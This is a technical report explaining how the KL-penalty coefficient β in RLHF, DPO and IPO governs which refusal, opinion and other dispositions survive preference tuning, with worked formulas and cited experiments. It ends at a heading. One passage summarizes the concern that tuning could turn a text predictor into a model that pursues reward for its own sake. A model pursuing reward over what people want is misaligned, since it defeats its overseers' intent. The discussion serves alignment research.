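# How the strength of regularization toward the reference model shapes which dispositions survive preference tuning

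## Preference tuning, the reference model and the penalty for leaving it

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model toward answers that people, or other models standing in for people, judge better. By then the model has habits from training on a very large body of text and usually also on examples of how an assistant should answer. It refuses some requests, agrees with some false claims and favours some opinions over others. Most preference-tuning methods reward the model for preferred answers and penalize it for moving away from a frozen earlier version of itself, the reference model. A single coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. This report examines which of the model's existing habits a given value of β keeps, strengthens or removes.

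### How a language model assigns probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one of them, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a response y with T tokens:

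π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that picks actions. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible responses to a prompt, nearly all of them with negligible probability. The chance that the model refuses a request is the total probability of every response that counts as a refusal.

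### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token of ordinary text. The resulting base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, which set the pattern for the methods that follow. The researchers started with GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors, whose work included writing demonstrations, or good answers written out in full. In a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, using about 13,000 prompts.

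The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From such pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

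P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. Predictions depend only on reward gaps, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. Unless someone rescales the rewards, the gap between two responses is the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other.

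Last comes reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the responses that scored well. Training aims to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's sampled responses. The second is the penalty, where π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In this convention, a large β means strong regularization.

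Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal in fewer steps. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged this objective into a loss on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Both β and π_ref appear in that loss, so questions about β arise for DPO too.

### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used this penalty in *Sequence Tutor*, before it was applied to chatbots. Their network wrote melodies note by note. It had learned from real tunes, but its melodies wandered. They wanted to reward it for following rules of music theory while keeping what it had learned from the data, because they did not trust the rules to capture everything that makes a tune good. So they froze a copy of the trained network as a "prior policy" and maximized E[r]/c − KL, where c is a constant.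 Multiplying by c gives the objective above, with c in place of β. They also applied the method to a network that generates molecules.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to language models trained with a learned reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction and to summarize articles, and they gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid, since labelers had judged text from the original model. In the fiction task it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

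Without a penalty, the objective favors the highest-scoring response and has no term for keeping the others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the best policy then puts all its probability on that single response, even when the reward perfectly measures what people want.

### What a nat measures

The KL divergence from the tuned model to the reference is an average log-ratio:

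KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y sampled from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. One nat means that the tuned model gives its own responses about 2.7 times the probability that the reference gives them, taking the geometric mean of the ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not formally a distance, though people call it one. In particular, its value depends on which model comes first.

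Take a reference model that refuses some class of request 30% of the time, and a tuned model that refuses it 99% of the time. Ignore the wording and count only the choice between refusing and complying:

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.70) ≈ 1.18 − 0.04 = 1.14 nats

Swapping the two models in the KL divergence gives 2.62 nats. The penalty also depends heavily on how often the reference model refuses. If it had refused once in a thousand times, the penalty for reaching a 99% refusal rate would be 6.8 nats, because the penalty is largest where the tuned model puts a lot of probability on something the reference almost never produces.

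The coefficient β converts these nats into units of reward. If a refusal scores Δ higher than compliance, raising the refusal rate from 30% to 99% increases the average reward by 0.69Δ and incurs a penalty of 1.14β. The gain exceeds the penalty once Δ is above about 1.65β. With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.165, which under the Bradley–Terry model means labelers prefer the refusal 54% of the time. With β = 1, they must prefer it 84% of the time. These are break-even points for this change, and finding the best refusal rate for a given β is a different calculation. A weak preference in the data can therefore overturn a habit when β is small but may fail to when β is large.

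Real responses differ in more than whether they refuse, so 1.14 nats is a lower bound. The divergence over whole responses equals the divergence of the refuse-or-comply choice plus the average divergence within the refusals and within the compliant answers. If tuning also changes the tone of the refusals, the total goes up.

Papers also report divergence per token, which is easy to confuse with divergence over the whole response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that the whole-response divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Suppose that the first token settles whether a 200-token response is a refusal, and that tuning changes nothing after it. All 1.14 nats then fall on the first token, and the average per token is 0.006 nats, which looks negligible. A steady 0.05 nats per token over the same length adds up to 10 nats. For comparison, Ziegler's group adjusted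 β during training to hold the whole-response divergence at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens. Divergences here are for whole responses unless otherwise noted.

Nobody computes the whole-response divergence exactly for a real model, because that would mean summing over every possible response. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe the usual workaround of sampling responses from the model being trained and adding up token-level estimates. β also doesn't fix the divergence in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

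### The reference is usually not the base model

The InstructGPT recipe penalizes the policy for moving away from the SFT model, not from GPT-3. Rafailov and colleagues also use the SFT model as π_ref whenever one is available, and Lambert says the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. But Ziegler's group used a model trained only to predict text, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) allows either kind of reference model.

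Some papers use "base" for a model that has already been fine-tuned. Rafailov's group calls the SFT model the "base reference policy". Shah's group reports using the "initial base model" as the reference throughout, but one of their starting models is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned into an assistant. In this report, "base model" always means a model trained only to predict text.

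The reference model can behave very differently from the base model. Suppose a base model refuses a class of harmful requests 5% of the time, supervised fine-tuning raises this to 95%, and preference tuning raises it to 96%. For the choice between refusing and complying, the tuned model's KL divergence is 0.001 nats from the reference model and 2.7 nats from the base model. A very strong penalty keeps the refusal rate near 95%, but it also preserves any bad habit the demonstrations taught. Strong regularization preserves whatever the reference model does, and the model may have learned much of that only in the preceding training stage.

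Recent pipelines add stages, and each can have its own reference or none. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model family that goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from the DPO checkpoint. The last stage has no KL penalty, because the developers found that dropping it permits freer updates and did not lead to over-optimization or unstable training. Their previous generation still had the penalty, with β between 0.03 and 0.1 according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six "RL-Zero" variants in the Olmo 3 family, which the developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Lambert still finds a KL penalty in most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026.

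### Dispositions as probabilities

Here, a disposition is the probability that a model shows a given kind of behaviour on a given set of prompts. Psychologists use the term for the tendencies underlying a person's responses, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) applies that sense to 25 language models. The researchers tested behaviour by putting models in 2,300 written situations and classifying their responses, because a model's answers about itself on a questionnaire may not match how it behaves.

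To estimate a disposition, one fixes the model, prompts and sampling settings, draws many responses, and counts how often each occurs. When only the meaning of the responses matters, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) calls for sorting equivalent responses into one category before counting them, and for validating the sorting, since it is part of the measurement.

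Base models can refuse harmful requests before any tuning. The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports a test of three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. The exact figures deserve some caution. The scoring looked for stock openings such as "I cannot", which misses other refusals. Each prompt also got only the model's most likely continuation, so 48% is the share of prompts refused, not the probability of refusal when responses are sampled. Two of the three models were released after ChatGPT, and their pretraining data may include its refusals, but the third predates it and still refused about half. In the discussion under the post, one participant reported that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare prompt and 100% when the prompt opened with a line describing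 a helpful assistant. The weights were the same in both cases, so a model's disposition to refuse has to be described relative to a set of prompts.

Preference tuning can also weaken a disposition. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, lowered the rate at which one model refused unsafe requests by 1.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.5 on another.

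Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured political lean with survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. Their score is the share of a model's partisan answers that match the Democratic majority, so 0.5 means no lean. They trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B to scores between 0.00 and 0.99, then trained each one further on new mixtures of opinions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy to about 0.5, regardless of its starting score. DPO on a balanced mixture left the scores close to where they started, and moving an extreme copy to 0.5 with DPO required a mixture with a clear majority of opposing answers.

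That is what one would expect if the reference model in DPO's loss anchors the model's existing behavior, since SFT has no such anchor. But SFT and DPO differ in other ways too. For instance, DPO learns from rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so comparing the two methods cannot isolate the effect of the penalty. Isolating it requires changing β alone while keeping the method and data fixed. We can work out what should happen then from the objective, most easily by following Korbak and colleagues in treating the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence.

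## The tuned model as a Bayesian posterior

The regularized objective has an exact optimal solution for any prompt, reward and β, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian posterior. The formula follows from algebra alone, but whether a model trained in practice resembles it depends on further assumptions, some of them doubtful.

### The best policy for a given β

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

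J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses. Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the total is 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Putting this expression for r into J makes π_ref cancel:

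J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and any other policy falls short of it by β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training on the regularized objective amounts to minimizing this divergence, which measures how far the model still is from the target π*. It differs from the divergence in the penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference.

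For two responses A and B, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp[(r_A − r_B) / β]

The tuned model's odds between two responses are the reference odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. Tuning multiplies the total probability of a class of responses, such as refusals, by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses in that class, and divides the result by Z. If all refusals have one reward and all compliant answers have another, the same odds formula applies to the two classes.

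Suppose that refusals score 0.5 higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means labelers prefer them 62% of the time. The best refusal rate is then:

| β | Reference refuses 30% | Reference refuses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 96% |

At β = 0.1, a mild preference makes the tuned model refuse almost always if the reference refused 30% of the time, but less than half the time if the reference hardly ever refused. Reaching a 99% refusal rate takes a reward gap of 5.4β if the reference refused 30% of the time, and 11.5β if it refused 0.1% of the time. At the break-even gap of 1.65β worked out earlier for moving from 30% to 99%, the best refusal rate is 69%.

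As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the tilted distribution approaches the reference. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses. If several tie for the highest score, they keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. But at exactly β = 0, the reference drops out of the objective, so any split among the tied responses is equally good.

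### Bayes' rule and variational inference

Bayes' rule has the same form when written with odds. The posterior odds of two hypotheses equal their prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In the tilted distribution, the hypotheses are responses A and B, the reference model gives their prior odds, and exp[(r_A − r_B)/β] takes the place of the likelihood ratio.

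To complete the match, Korbak and colleagues need evidence to condition on, so they introduce a yes-or-no variable called optimality and set the probability of "yes" for a response y to exp(r(y)). Since no probability can exceed 1, rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this without changing the posterior. Conditioning the reference model on "yes" then gives the tilted distribution for β = 1. Dividing the rewards by β first gives the distribution for other values of β.

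In one of their examples, this is ordinary conditioning. Let r(y) be the log of the probability that y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is a probability, and at β = 1 the tilted distribution is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Conditioning also works with a hard rule. If a dialogue system must never curse, one can delete every response that contains a curse and rescale the rest, keeping their relative probabilities the same. β then has no effect, because the reward gap between allowed and forbidden responses is infinite.

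No one can compute a posterior over all possible responses directly. The standard alternative is variational inference, which means choosing a family of manageable distributions and searching for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Here the family consists of every distribution the network can represent, and reinforcement learning is the search method. Dividing the objective by β gives log Z − KL(π ‖ π*), known in statistics as the evidence lower bound.

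Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews an older form of this idea called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring which actions an optimal agent would have taken. The equivalence to exact inference holds when the environment is deterministic, as it is when a model writes a response and each chosen token is added to the text. When the environment is random, choosing actions corresponds to variational inference instead. For example, an agent that searches the web cannot choose the results, but conditioning on success would make lucky results more probable along with good actions. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that most methods in this family start from a uniform prior, which turns the KL penalty into a bonus for randomness. In preference tuning, the prior is a trained language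 model, which carries far more information.

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it separates two problems, defining the target distribution and approximating it. The target may misrepresent what people want, or training may fail to reach a good target. Training is only one way to approximate the target. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, use a small learned model to predict how well each will do, and periodically drop weak runs and duplicate strong ones. With enough runs and accurate predictions, the surviving runs approximately follow the tilted distribution. With enough computation at the time of use, the method outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on tasks such as online shopping. In practice, though, they may keep only the best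 run, which goes back to maximizing reward.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula in reverse. It gives the best policy for a reward, so it also gives the reward for which a policy is best:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is too expensive to compute. But β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula:

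P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two language models give to two responses. One can therefore fit the policy to the labelers' choices directly. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

averaged over the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues call β log [π/π_ref] the implicit reward. A response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference has an implicit reward of 0.07 at β = 0.1. To express a 73% preference for A over B, a reward gap of 1, the policy must multiply the odds of A against B by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and by 2.7 at β = 1.

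Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no generality. Any Bradley–Terry reward can be written this way using some policy, up to a constant for each prompt that does not affect the best policy. During training, the loss raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with more weight on pairs where the implicit reward is still higher for y_l. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate into poor text. β also scales the size of each step.

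If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences and there is enough data, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum, the tilted distribution. The Bayesian interpretation therefore applies to both methods, as do most of the objections to it.

### The likelihood is a stipulation

In a typical Bayesian analysis, the likelihood describes how the data arose. For example, a doctor who updates on a positive test needs to know how often the test is positive in people with and without the disease. But nobody observes the optimality variable. Korbak and colleagues define its probability as exp(r) because this yields the right formula, and they describe exponentiating the reward as the standard choice among several.

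The observed data are the labelers' choices, which do have a likelihood, given by the Bradley–Terry formula. But reward model training finds a single reward that fits the choices well, as DPO does with its implicit reward, and neither method represents how uncertain the fit is. Two reward models with identical scores produce identical tilted distributions, even if one was trained on 1,000 comparisons and the other on 100,000. A Bayesian who was unsure about the reward would average over the possible rewards, and would usually update less when there was little data. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) addresses a related problem in control as inference. In reinforcement learning, the system being controlled is not fully known, and the paper presents a modified method, K-learning, as a principled way to do the statistical inference this requires.

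So the posterior in Korbak's sense is a distribution over possible responses, given a reward, not over what people want.

### β as a temperature on the evidence

Preference tuning also responds to more data differently than a Bayesian update does. As observations accumulate in a Bayesian update, the likelihood ratio usually grows and the prior matters less. In preference tuning, more comparisons improve the estimate of r, but the factor exp[(r_A − r_B)/β] settles at a fixed value. The reference model therefore keeps its influence however many labels the developers collect, and β sets how strong that influence is.

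Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises every likelihood ratio to its tenth power, as if the same evidence had arrived ten times from independent sources. If 62% of labelers prefer a refusal to the alternative, the odds in its favor are about 1.65 to 1. The update multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by that 1.65 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. Physicists and statisticians call this kind of parameter a temperature. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case in which there is no penalty and the update is infinite, which is equivalent to taking the observation as absolute truth.

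Successive rounds of tuning also add up. Suppose developers tune a model to its optimum, make the result the new reference model, and tune again with the same reward and β. The second round multiplies the distribution by exp(r/β) again, so the final model is the tilted distribution for β/2 relative to the original reference. Ten such rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1. Korbak likes that, in the Bayesian view, each stage of training supplies the prior for the next. Because the rounds add up, the last stage's β is a poor measure of how strongly the whole pipeline protects the dispositions of an early checkpoint.

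### Whether training reaches the target

The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions, and a training run explores only some of those.

If the reference model shows a behaviour once in a billion responses and labelers prefer it 89% of the time, the formula at β = 0.1 gives it half of the tuned model's output. But reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces. A run that samples a few million responses will probably never include the behaviour, unless training on other responses makes it more common. Very rare behaviours may therefore stay rare even when the optimum would make them frequent.

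Rafailov and colleagues found direct evidence that training can fall short of the optimum. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and recorded reward and KL divergence across 22 runs of several methods. DPO got more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, at every divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. If both had reached the optimum, they would have lain on the same curve, so at least PPO fell short. The test covers only one small model and one task, but the reward was known exactly, so errors in the reward cannot explain the gap.

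DPO has a similar problem. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that its KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the model during training. Many developers also stop training early, whatever the method. Hubinger and colleagues regard early stopping as implicit regularization and suspect that in practice it differs little from an explicit penalty, but they do not think the formal result applies to it. They also point out that models tuned by reinforcement learning often collapse onto a narrow set of outputs, which should not happen at the Bayesian optimum.

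Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, average reward rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilted distribution does produce this law in a simple case. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. But this derivation compares the optima for different values of β, whereas the Anthropic measurements came from checkpoints along training runs. It does not show that a half-trained model is the optimum for some larger β. The match suggests that such checkpoints resemble tilted distributions in their average reward, but it does not show whether they resemble them in other respects.

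### Pairs that always go one way

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a case in which β fails to keep the tuned policy close to the reference model. If labelers always prefer A to B, the reward gap between them must be infinite, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only for an infinite gap. Dividing that gap by any β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never produces B, however strong the regularization.

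Preference data are often unanimous, even though unanimous preferences may be rare. If 80% of people prefer A, three labelers will all choose A about half the time. With a single label per pair, the observed preference is always 100%. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and one label. On such data, the DPO loss for each pair taken alone keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

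In practice, a network uses the same weights for all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly offset each other, and training ends after a finite number of steps. Reinforcement learning has some extra protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models tend to underfit such data, partly because developers regularize them, and the resulting scores are finite, so the KL penalty can still have an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same diagnosis and adds that DPO may end up making deterministic choices.

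Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard objective amounts to maximizing the average log-odds of winning against a comparison response, minus the KL penalty. IPO replaces the log-odds with the plain probability of winning. This acts as a reward between 0 and 1, so no odds can change by more than a factor of exp(1/β). In its practical form, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes it, the loss for each pair is

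( log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )²

The minimum now lies at a finite gap of 1/(2β). If a dataset contains just two responses, compared many times, the optimal factor on the odds of A against B is:

| Labels favoring A | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 4 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 0.1 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 1.65 |
| 100% | 0.1 | infinite | 148 |

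The same β means different things in the two methods. IPO gains stability by setting a target gap, but with one label per pair, that gap is the same for every pair, whether the winner was much better or barely better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* argues that this pushes too hard on close pairs and too little on clear ones.

IPO's optimum also depends on which responses labelers saw. The reward is a response's win rate against a set of alternatives, so changing the alternatives changes the optimum, even with the same labelers, reference model and β. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the explicit formula to separate the effect of the alternatives from the effect of the reference model.

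DPO and IPO share another gap, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Their losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 2% each, and the loss is lowest when A is four times as likely as B. A policy that gives them 3.2% and 0.8% meets that condition, but so does one that gives them 0.004% and 0.001% and puts the rest of its probability on responses nobody compared. The losses are equal, though the second policy may be very far from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but their proof assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference model could produce, and real datasets often have only two responses per prompt.

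For DPO, the Bayesian formula describes what would happen with unlimited comparisons covering all prompts and responses. With real data, whether a disposition survives often depends on how the network generalizes from the pairs it has seen, which the formula does not specify.

### Tuning as conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues extend the Bayesian reading by treating a base model as a predictor of text and a prompt as a condition. The model predicts what comes next, given that a document begins with the prompt. Preference tuning could then impose conditions that are hard to put in a prompt, such as "the following text satisfies these criteria". Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces such a conditioned predictor. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

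The tilted distribution gives some support, since at the optimum the tuned model is a reweighted version of the reference. But Korbak separates this claim about the limit from the stronger claim about models trained in practice. Hubinger and colleagues describe how the stronger claim could fail. To predict human writing, a base model needs machinery for predicting agents that pursue goals. Tuning might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs, so that the model pursues high reward instead of predicting text. They argue that a KL penalty should help because it forces the model to stay capable of general prediction. A model that predicts text and one that pursues reward could give the same responses in training but behave differently elsewhere. The formula concerns the probabilities of responses to training prompts, so it does not settle which kind of model produces them.

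The condition can also be unclear. A reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise corresponds to the condition "there is a cat", although the update only multiplies the odds of a cat by exp(1/β). A reward for how beautiful people find a picture fits several conditions, including that the picture is beautiful and that its maker wanted the raters' approval. Hubinger and colleagues recommend rewards that are the log of an estimated probability, as in Korbak's example of inoffensive text, or at least bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update. Ordinary reward models aren't guaranteed to have either property.

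The choice of reference also determines which model the update conditions. Hubinger and colleagues have a pretrained predictor in mind, but the usual reference is a model that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In that case, the update conditions the original predictor only if SFT also conditioned it.

### A distribution or a decision-maker

A developer can use the Bayesian view to work out what each β would do at the optimum, but not to decide which β to choose. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on choices such as hyperparameters. If rewards were true log-likelihoods, β = 1 would be the natural value. Bradley–Terry rewards have no such default, and developers find values like 0.1 by trial and error.

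A more basic objection is that the posterior may be the wrong target. A model that advises someone or writes a program is making a decision, and a good decision-maker picks the option that looks best instead of sampling from a range of decent ones. If users want ten different drafts, the reward can be designed to favor variety across the ten, and staying close to an earlier model is a crude substitute for that. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the model exploring during training and, as Ziegler's group intended, keeps the reward model's scores valid.

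Korbak and colleagues disagree, arguing that the KL term is useful even with a perfect reward. They want a full distribution because it lets people measure a model's uncertainty, and because a language model's single most probable output is often poor. They also argue that reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, while methods that minimize a divergence to a target without reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for the success. This comparison shows that a divergence term is useful, but the practical reading implies the same, so the comparison does not favor the Bayesian reading over the practical one.

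Korbak later gave a different defense. He argued that developers can never be certain they have specified the right reward, and that human text carries a lot of implicit information about what people want, so staying close to it is a safety constraint. The reply about variety also has a technical problem, because the usual reward scores one response at a time and so cannot represent a preference about a whole set. Korbak suggests that some goals, such as honest expressions of uncertainty, may need feedback on a distribution of responses.

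Both sides accept the tilted distribution as the optimum for a given β, but they disagree about how β should change as rewards improve. If the penalty only compensates for bad rewards and poor exploration, β should fall toward zero as those problems are solved, and inherited dispositions would then survive only where they increase the reward or don't affect it. If the reference model contains information that no reward captures, some regularization should remain.

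## The coefficient that is set and the distance actually travelled

For a given reward and reference model, β determines how far the tilted distribution lies from the reference, and lowering β can only increase that distance. How far a trained model actually moves also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of steps, the form of the loss and how the software estimates the penalty. Two models trained with the same β can therefore end up at very different distances from the reference.

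### β as a gradient scale in DPO

For a preference pair, let Δ be the amount by which tuning has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one:

Δ = log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−βΔ)

β appears twice in this slope. Inside σ, it determines when the pair counts as learned, because the slope fades once Δ is well above 1/β. A smaller β leaves more room to move, as the Bayesian formula predicts. In front of σ, β multiplies the whole slope. At the start of training Δ is zero for every pair and the slope is −β/2, so a β ten times smaller makes the first gradient ten times smaller too.

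Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured what this does to a trained model. The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, and HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. The learning rate stayed the same across 14 values of β, including these:

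| β | KL from reference, nats per token | Average Δ on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

When β is 0.0025 or higher, stronger regularization keeps the model closer to the reference, as expected. Below that the relationship reverses, and β = 0.0005 left the model closer to the reference than β = 0.075 did. The distances are also large, since one nat per token comes to 200 nats over a 200-token response if the average holds throughout.

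Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when the size of the slope falls below some threshold τ, which stands in for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the gap at which training stops:

Δ = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the slope is under the threshold from the first step and the model barely moves. The gap is widest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks after that. A τ of about 0.0006 fits the sweep, which means the model barely moves when β is below 0.0012 and the gap is widest near β = 0.00275. Since τ was estimated from the same data, the fit shows only that the curve has the right shape. The two largest values of β had just one run each.

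Most language model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of SGD. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Multiplying every gradient by β scales both quantities equally, so β cancels. However, Adam also adds a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When gradients are so small that this constant dominates, the steps shrink with β again. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happens below about β = 10⁻⁶ in one setup and 10⁻⁵ in another. In AdamW runs, the model stayed near the reference at values of 10⁻⁶ and below but moved clearly away from it at 10⁻³. Ordinary settings such as 0.01 or 0.1 are far above both estimates.

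Adam removes the dead zone at ordinary settings, but β still does not reliably control distance. Early steps are about the same size whatever β is. Runs with different β diverge only as pairs lose their influence, which happens at a Δ of around 1/β, or about 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. A short run may end before many pairs get that far, in which case the two settings should leave the model at similar distances from the reference.

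The loss curve does not show the difference either, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained the same model on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, with β = 0.01 and again with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six epochs the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but the divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answer quality, differed by about 14 percentage points. Divergence also depended on training time, and the β = 0.01 run was at 0.47 nats per token after half an epoch. The losses were not this close on every dataset, but in each comparison the run with the smaller β and proportionally higher learning rate moved farther from the reference model.

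Kruzhilov recommends dividing the DPO loss by β, which would remove the factor of β from the gradient without moving the minimum. IPO has the opposite coupling. Its initial slope is −1/β, so under SGD a smaller β produces larger first steps.

### The same number in different losses

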